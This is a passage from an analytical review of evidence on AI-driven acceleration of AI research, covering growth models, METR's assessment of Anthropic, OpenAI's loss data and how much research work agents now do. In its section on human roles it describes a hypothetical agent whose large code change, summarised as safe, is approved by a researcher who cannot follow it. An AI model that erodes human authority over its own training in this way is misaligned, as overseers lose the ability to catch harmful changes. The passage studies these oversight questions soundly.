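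They then made one change, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on running them. With this change, the figure is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that labour can't replace frontier experiments at all. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI.

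The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from one press report, which put OpenAI's at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments, which the second version is about, never changed. The first result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

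Eth and Davidson have a good reply to the whole objection, which is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If doubling *S* also halves the compute per experiment, the company can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so effort doubles however poorly one substitutes for the other, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1.

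This works only if the experiments keep producing models of the same capability. If researchers need to test ideas close to the scale of the current best model, they will use the compute they save to run bigger experiments, not more of them. So the argument about compute is largely about whether small experiments predict results at large scale. The evidence so far is mixed. Karpathy's agent found changes that still worked on a network twice as deep, but the quick check in the linear-attention search greatly overstated the winner's advantage.

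### Gains that appear only at scale

Many estimates of *r* rely on a trend reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given quality of text prediction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that factor from its parts. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes made training only 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the gains partly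 overlapped.

The missing gains seem to lie at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

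If that is right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from companies buying more chips, which let them benefit more from ideas they already had. A loop on fixed hardware would lose this benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which later summarized the results, reports that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rates of efficiency by that of staff gives an *r* of about 1.07 at frontier scale and 0.47 at small scale. A company that stayed at today's frontier scale would probably have an *r* between these two values.

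The reconstruction's figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the data, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a factor of only about seven, or 20% of the total gains. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to many small changes. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and better training data, which may matter more today.

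Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scales, but suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at scale because they were scaling up. An algorithm that made the best use of a small training run was of little interest to a company about to train a model ten times as large. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would look for different algorithms. That is plausible, and academic groups with few chips already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how much they would find.

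### A threshold in index points

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers, also offer the most direct test of whether the loop sustains itself today. They follow an improvement once around the loop and multiply three responses:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the first at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling the compute behind a model adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume doubling software efficiency does the same.

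They found almost no direct evidence on the second response, so they worked out how large it would have to be. Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace from falling.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave little or no speed-up then, and take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 at face value. That implies an uplift of about 9% per point. To reach 15%, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. With Kwa's more cautious figure of 2.5, the uplift per point is only 6%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be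 getting stronger.

The conclusion is reasonable, but two of the figures behind it are uncertain. The 9% is an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would be the same, but the recent rate would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, including one in which efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. With research inputs still tripling, this would lower the threshold to about 7%. The staff's own estimate would then exceed the threshold, but Kwa's would not.

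A loop may pass the test only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed. After that, the pace of progress depends on the parts of training they can't improve.

### Improvements that spread between companies

These tests treat AI development as a single loop, but companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use the same tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when improvements spread between companies in these ways.

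Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it means how many people each infected person infects. Here it means how much further improvement each improvement brings about, after allowing for work that is lost before it reaches a finished model and for the rising difficulty of progress. Improvements multiply if the number is above 1, but if it is below 1, each improvement leads to a shrinking series of further ones.

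Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's feedback loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined loop would, because each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements in total. Measurements of either company alone would not show this.

In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of companies that were all below the threshold went from human-level to superhuman AI faster than a group of closed laboratories, although the network put less effort into research. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much one company's progress adds to another's. The example also counts the full value of one company's idea towards a rival's progress, although the rival may have been about to find the idea anyway.

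Two other results don't depend on the network. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Improvements also multiply only once per development cycle, so with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers the company adds.

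In Burtsev's main model, rising difficulty eventually pushes the number back below 1. A new architecture could create more room for improvement and start another episode.

### Diminishing returns and the wider economy

The philosopher David Thorstad, in a 2024 paper against the singularity hypothesis, argues that we should expect this sort of ending from the start. The hypothesis depends on growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, and Thorstad sees little evidence for such growth and several reasons to doubt it, including that new ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

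But the growth model already includes this effect, as β, so the question is how strong it is. Chips are a weak example for the sceptic, because density doubled about 20 times over the period while the research workforce doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of around 5. Some of this return came from the increasingly large factories that accompanied the research, but steeply rising costs are compatible with a high *r*.

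The acceleration also doesn't have to last long to matter. Davidson and Houlden expect it to run out, but they still estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are guesses based on the same uncertain inputs, but they answer the objection that growth can't speed up forever.

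In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science as a whole already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. He said that exponentially growing resources have nevertheless produced only roughly linear progress, because coordination gets harder and each field uses up its easy discoveries. The best reply is that a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, whereas a more efficient model gives a company more AI researchers on the same day. We therefore can't infer from the history of science what would happen if discoveries did add researchers.

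Evidence from the agents themselves is harder to dismiss. METR compared how much people and agents speed up NanoGPT training per dollar spent. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped finding any. The agent result comes from a single run, and the feedback loop could still work if the next model gets further before it stalls. Still, the result suggests that running more copies of the same agent, which the growth model counts as extra effort, is worth less than the growth model assumes.

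Other sceptics think the loop is too narrow. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's value would come from automating work across the whole economy, not just research. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, whose case for automating programming is discussed above. According to the podcast listing for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he still considers an intelligence explosion implausible, but he and Tamay Besiroglu expect an economy that doubles every year or two. On this view, AI progress needs chips, power and data, and only a growing economy can supply them.

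The size of the world economy sets a hard limit on AI spending. If that spending started at 1% of world output and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed world output in about five years. The growth of computing power would have to slow long before then to a rate the economy could pay for.

However, the objection applies to a loop that runs on existing chips only if research needs more compute than the company already has, which is part of the earlier dispute about experiments. The economy can also strengthen the feedback. In the fullest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI raises revenue, which companies spend on chips that produce better AI. This effect adds to that of the software loop, so the two together could sustain themselves even if the software loop alone could not, though no faster than companies can build data centres.

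### Measuring the disputed quantities

Premise 4 is therefore open. The estimates of *r* are close to 1, which is enough to sustain the feedback only if experiments come to require fewer resources, as everything else does. An experiment could settle the question, which better arguments are unlikely to do.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measuring each team's progress. This would be very expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents, whose number can also vary far more than the size of a human team. The table shows the research effort predicted under different assumptions when labour rises and compute stays fixed, starting from equal weights.

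| How labour and compute combine | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 5.5 | 500 |
| Equal-weighted product | 3.2 | 32 |
| Forethought's case, ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Neither can replace the other | 1 | 1 |

A noisy experiment could not separate the two middle rows at ten times the labour, but it could easily do so at 1,000 times. The company could measure *r* itself by having the same agents work through several rounds on fixed hardware and recording how much effort each further doubling of efficiency took. Retraining the winning designs at a larger scale would test whether the results of the small experiments still held. Ho and Whitfill also want studies that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, since the two may not be equally easy to automate.

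Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could also publish much of the data needed without running any experiments, because they already know how much compute their models use.

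## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models predict text. These data provide the most direct measurements so far of whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole (premise 3) and whether the gains lead to further gains (premise 4). Both sets track how fast the models improve, so they don't depend on how much a line of code is worth or on people's impressions of their own speed.

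### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access to their models.

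*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. The team did not ask to try these models. The date of internal access matters for a feedback loop because a model can help build its successor for months before its public release, if it is released at all.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence that Anthropic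 sped up, but very little of the evidence about why.

### How much faster

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The finding may not extend to open-ended work, where AI was weaker in the evidence covered in earlier sections.

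The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. The ratio depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
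|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump as well as a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the next row is wider because benchmarks can rank tasks by difficulty but have no natural unit for how much harder one task is than another. If an index places hard tasks too far apart, recent models will seem to have advanced more than they did. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to several lower or higher figures.

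dprkay's version addresses a different problem. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, and a company then trains an unusually large model that adds six points once. Over the following year the index rises 21 points, and a straight line through it looks 1.4 times as steep, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Over two years the rise is 36 points instead of 30, and the apparent speed-up shrinks to 1.2. More recent models therefore help to tell a jump from a lasting change.

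Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could have been such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. The unreleased models do not fit that explanation because they continued along the steeper line. Adding the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Some acceleration is therefore likely even if Mythos was a jump, but a doubling is less certain.

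A slow patch before October 2025 would also inflate the ratio, since METR divides by the pace of that period.

### Whether AI was the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. The 80% is a subjective guess, and METR's reasons for it are redacted. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's 80% share of the gain would be 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

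The interviews suggest a plausible way that AI could speed up research. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI people test far more ideas. Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because it leaves out this kind of substitution. But another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. dprkay points out that one employee's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

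The most specific rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series of short posts that began in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to nostalgebraist, that was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024, but they show a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were then too weak. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year or more later.

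I think this is a serious alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, and METR's own view of late 2025 is compatible with it. The faster pace lasted, but that isn't evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its break. METR saw Anthropic's internal measurements of reinforcement learning, which should have helped it judge the explanation, but readers can't see how it did so.

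### The doubling threshold

A factor of two also has a formal meaning at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

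- It observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research is a plausible explanation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August public risk report that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

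METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report.

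Part of this dispute is about wording. METR compared the recent pace with the pace in one 19-month period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. On the other hand, the policy doesn't require AI alone to have doubled the pace. If it did, and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast.

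The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Anthropic measures a factor of about 1.9 and expects its models to become more useful, so it would be hard for the company to deny that it meets this condition. Cotra's reading therefore seems reasonable, although the measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.9 from one of 2.1. The difference hardly matters for premise 3, because both figures are above the more cautious estimates for the spring and summer, which range from 1.27 to 1.66.

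### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra then estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of the whole company, people must be working perhaps ten times faster. Her estimate takes three steps, each of which requires an assumption.

1. Capability depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two add up. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software that used to contribute half of the total must then improve three times as fast, and software that used to contribute two thirds must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
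2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and combine as a product, as in √(*L* · *K*). With the usual supply of compute, labour must then rise by the square of the required speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring used to offset this, but it can't keep up with the new pace, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary factor at about ten.

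The factor of ten means that each researcher would do ten days of work in one, which is worth more than having ten people work in parallel. Redwood Research read the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff in the same demanding sense.

The first step also assumes that when the rise in the index doubles, the growth of effective compute doubles too. If a new training method raises benchmark scores more than general ability, the calculation starts from too high a number, and the result is sensitive to that number. The table shows the results of the first two steps for different starting numbers, before any allowance for rising difficulty.

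| Overall pace and AI's share of the gain | Labour speed-up if software supplied half of earlier growth | If software supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, all due to AI | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 1.9, 80% due to AI | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.4, 80% due to AI | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The bottom row uses METR's estimate with other developers included, and it is close to the uplift of 2.5 that Kwa estimated in July. Someone who prefers that estimate need not believe in a tenfold speed-up.

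The square in the second step could make the required speed-up too small or too large. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments, people need a larger speed-up. With the intermediate formula from the previous section (ρ = −0.2), tripling the pace of software progress would take about 12 times the labour instead of nine. If AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment, they need a smaller speed-up.

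The effect of the third step depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. In the growth model from the previous section, doubling the pace of software progress requires labour to be four times as fast at the start, about seven times after three months, 12 times after six months and 36 times after a year. This assumes *r* = 1, no duplicated work, and software efficiency that tripled every year before the pace doubled. If AI had been the sole cause since October 2025, Anthropic's staff would now need to work 36 times as fast. Either AI became the main cause only recently, as METR believes, or progress gets harder more slowly than the model assumes.

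Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls in October, when they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because people's past estimates of their own speed-up have been unreliable. I put more weight on the direction of Cotra's argument than on the number. If AI is responsible for a large part of a doubling, its effect on labour must be well above a factor of two.

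### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies use a different measure, pretraining loss, to set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He also released OpenAI's own figures, even though they would inform competitors.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

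loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. OpenAI tests on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

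In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a speedup of about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

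The ratio is large partly because the loss fell so little in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in that period, the recent pace would be only about three times as fast.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI's sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which can alter the average loss per token, doesn't explain a break in 2026 because it came with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI may also have begun to train on a larger share of code, which would lower the loss on code more than on other text.

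Even if the break is real, the losses don't show what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas people had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power for which it had previously lacked a working training recipe. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time to scale up again.

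gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. It fits both the flat years and the sudden fall, and it makes a prediction, since the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Raschka asks for the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help. If the loss fell further than the extra compute can explain, better algorithms or data must have contributed, though the plot still wouldn't show whether people or AI had found them. Pachocki writes only that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't think AI had already produced one in early 2026.

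### Why the capability indices show no break

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break at the time when OpenAI's base models apparently began to improve seven times as fast. Such a change might be expected to make OpenAI's finished models improve faster too. The MCI comes from the November update in which Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's longer tasks.

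On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less closely than its reports. A model's performance depends on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses additional output, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Benchmarks usually let models write a lot before they answer, so a company can raise its scores by improving either ability. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

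Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI could therefore have progressed rapidly in 2024 and 2025 while its pretraining loss stayed flat, then kept the same overall pace in 2026 by improving pretraining instead. If so, the sevenfold figure mostly reflects a change in where progress came from.

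The note offers this only as a hypothesis, but METR could test it by comparing the same models with a tight limit on how much they can write. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should follow the loss more closely and show a break in 2026. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration is a partial precedent. It found faster progress on three of four measures, but not on the one built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted settings.

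Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss. That supports METR's explanation of the mismatch at OpenAI.

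METR reads the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test texts, so we can't compare their losses directly, but the shapes of the curves are still informative. Anthropic had no long stall and shows a weaker acceleration, as we would expect if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up.

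The same curve is a problem for nostalgebraist's account of Anthropic, because if reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, its late introduction can't explain why pretraining also sped up. Something else must have contributed, such as better algorithms, better data or more compute. AI assistance is another possible explanation, but the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the others.

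### Whether the gains are compounding

Compounding self-improvement should make the pace of progress keep rising. METR's main analysis of Anthropic and its analysis of OpenAI's losses each fit two straight lines with one break between them. This is evidence that the pace changed once, which a new training method or a cleared backlog could also cause.

dprkay suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. A steepening curve of that kind would be better evidence of a feedback loop, but dprkay also warns that the uncertainty in the scores is large enough for the pattern to be noise. The rise in the published estimates from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't settle it either, because adding data to a fit can change the estimate of a constant slope.

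However, a straight line doesn't rule out feedback. According to Cotra's third step, keeping progress at twice its old pace takes more and more research effort. If hiring and compute grow no faster than before, AI has to supply the difference, so its contribution must be rising even while the line stays straight. In the growth model, this feedback would be strong enough to maintain the new pace but not to increase it.

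This inference depends on METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI, and there is no comparable attribution for OpenAI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR had strong evidence that the main obstacles were absent or merely found no sign of them. Employees described early signs of AI working more autonomously on some parts of model training. But METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research, so the pace still depended on how quickly those people could use the help.

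## The work that people still do

Premise 5 is that AI can also take over the work still left to people. Agents already do much of the coding, but people can be central to the loop in other ways, and the evidence on each differs a lot.

### Four roles

People can do work such as writing code and running experiments. They can also decide which problems and experiments are worth the effort, check whether a result is correct and answers the question, and have the authority to approve or stop a step.

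People are central to doing, choosing and checking the work if progress would slow sharply or go wrong without them. This test doesn't work for authority, because the self-improvement loop might run faster if nobody could stop it. People have real authority if they can halt or redirect the loop and know enough to tell when they should.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company decides that its model should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. An agent writes the code, tries 40 mixes of training data overnight and recommends one. The researcher tests the model trained on that mix on new problems, finds that it has become worse at algebra, and keeps the mix out of the next big training run. The agent did nearly all the work, but the researcher chose the goal, checked the result and used their authority to reject it.

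A year later, the agent proposes a 6,000-line change to the training program and describes it as safe in a short summary. The researcher has one day to review the change, can't follow the code, and approves it. The researcher would have approved a harmful change with the same summary, and so no longer has any real authority. Chan and colleagues include this point in their definition of oversight, which requires people to understand the research process as well as exercise informed control over it.

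Premise 5 requires AI to take over choosing, doing and checking the work. It doesn't require people to give up authority, but each approval takes time, so a company in a hurry has a reason to make approvals quick.

### Doing the work

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure beforehand what the answer will look like. Another Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

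That standard is somewhat generous, because a user who doesn't notice a bug won't correct it, and a judge from the same family of models may miss it too. Staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over. These problems make the 76% uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Agents can also do the engineering for an entire research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents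 to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Other kinds of work are less automated. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two that score highest on the group's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can direct an investigation, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's own idea was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion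 better in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and in those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The results differ so much because of how Anthropic selected the moments. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good researchers, and each independently chooses a good next step 80% of the time. Ben does better than Ana in 80% of the moments when she chose badly, but he can at most match her in the moments when she chose well. Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge Ben's ability.

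Neither the 64% nor the 20% therefore shows whether Claude has better or worse judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The second set does rule out the possibility that the judge simply prefers whatever an AI suggests. The rise from 51% to 64% is also informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But a researcher has to know when to take Claude's advice to benefit from it, and Anthropic identified the detours only in hindsight.

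### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Choosing the next step is part of research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. The best measurements so far cover the design of experiments on a problem someone else has chosen.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. Each model or human expert described experiments in words, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. The test had eight tasks, such as choosing training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt set the human standard. A model that reached the same score in half the computing time got a multiplier of 2.

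Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have mainly become faster at reaching good results.

Nearly all the attempts came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the score in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

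The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they did badly. The researchers who had written the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, then settled on the first after five hours. Another run with a different model and scaffold failed in similar ways. However, the sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

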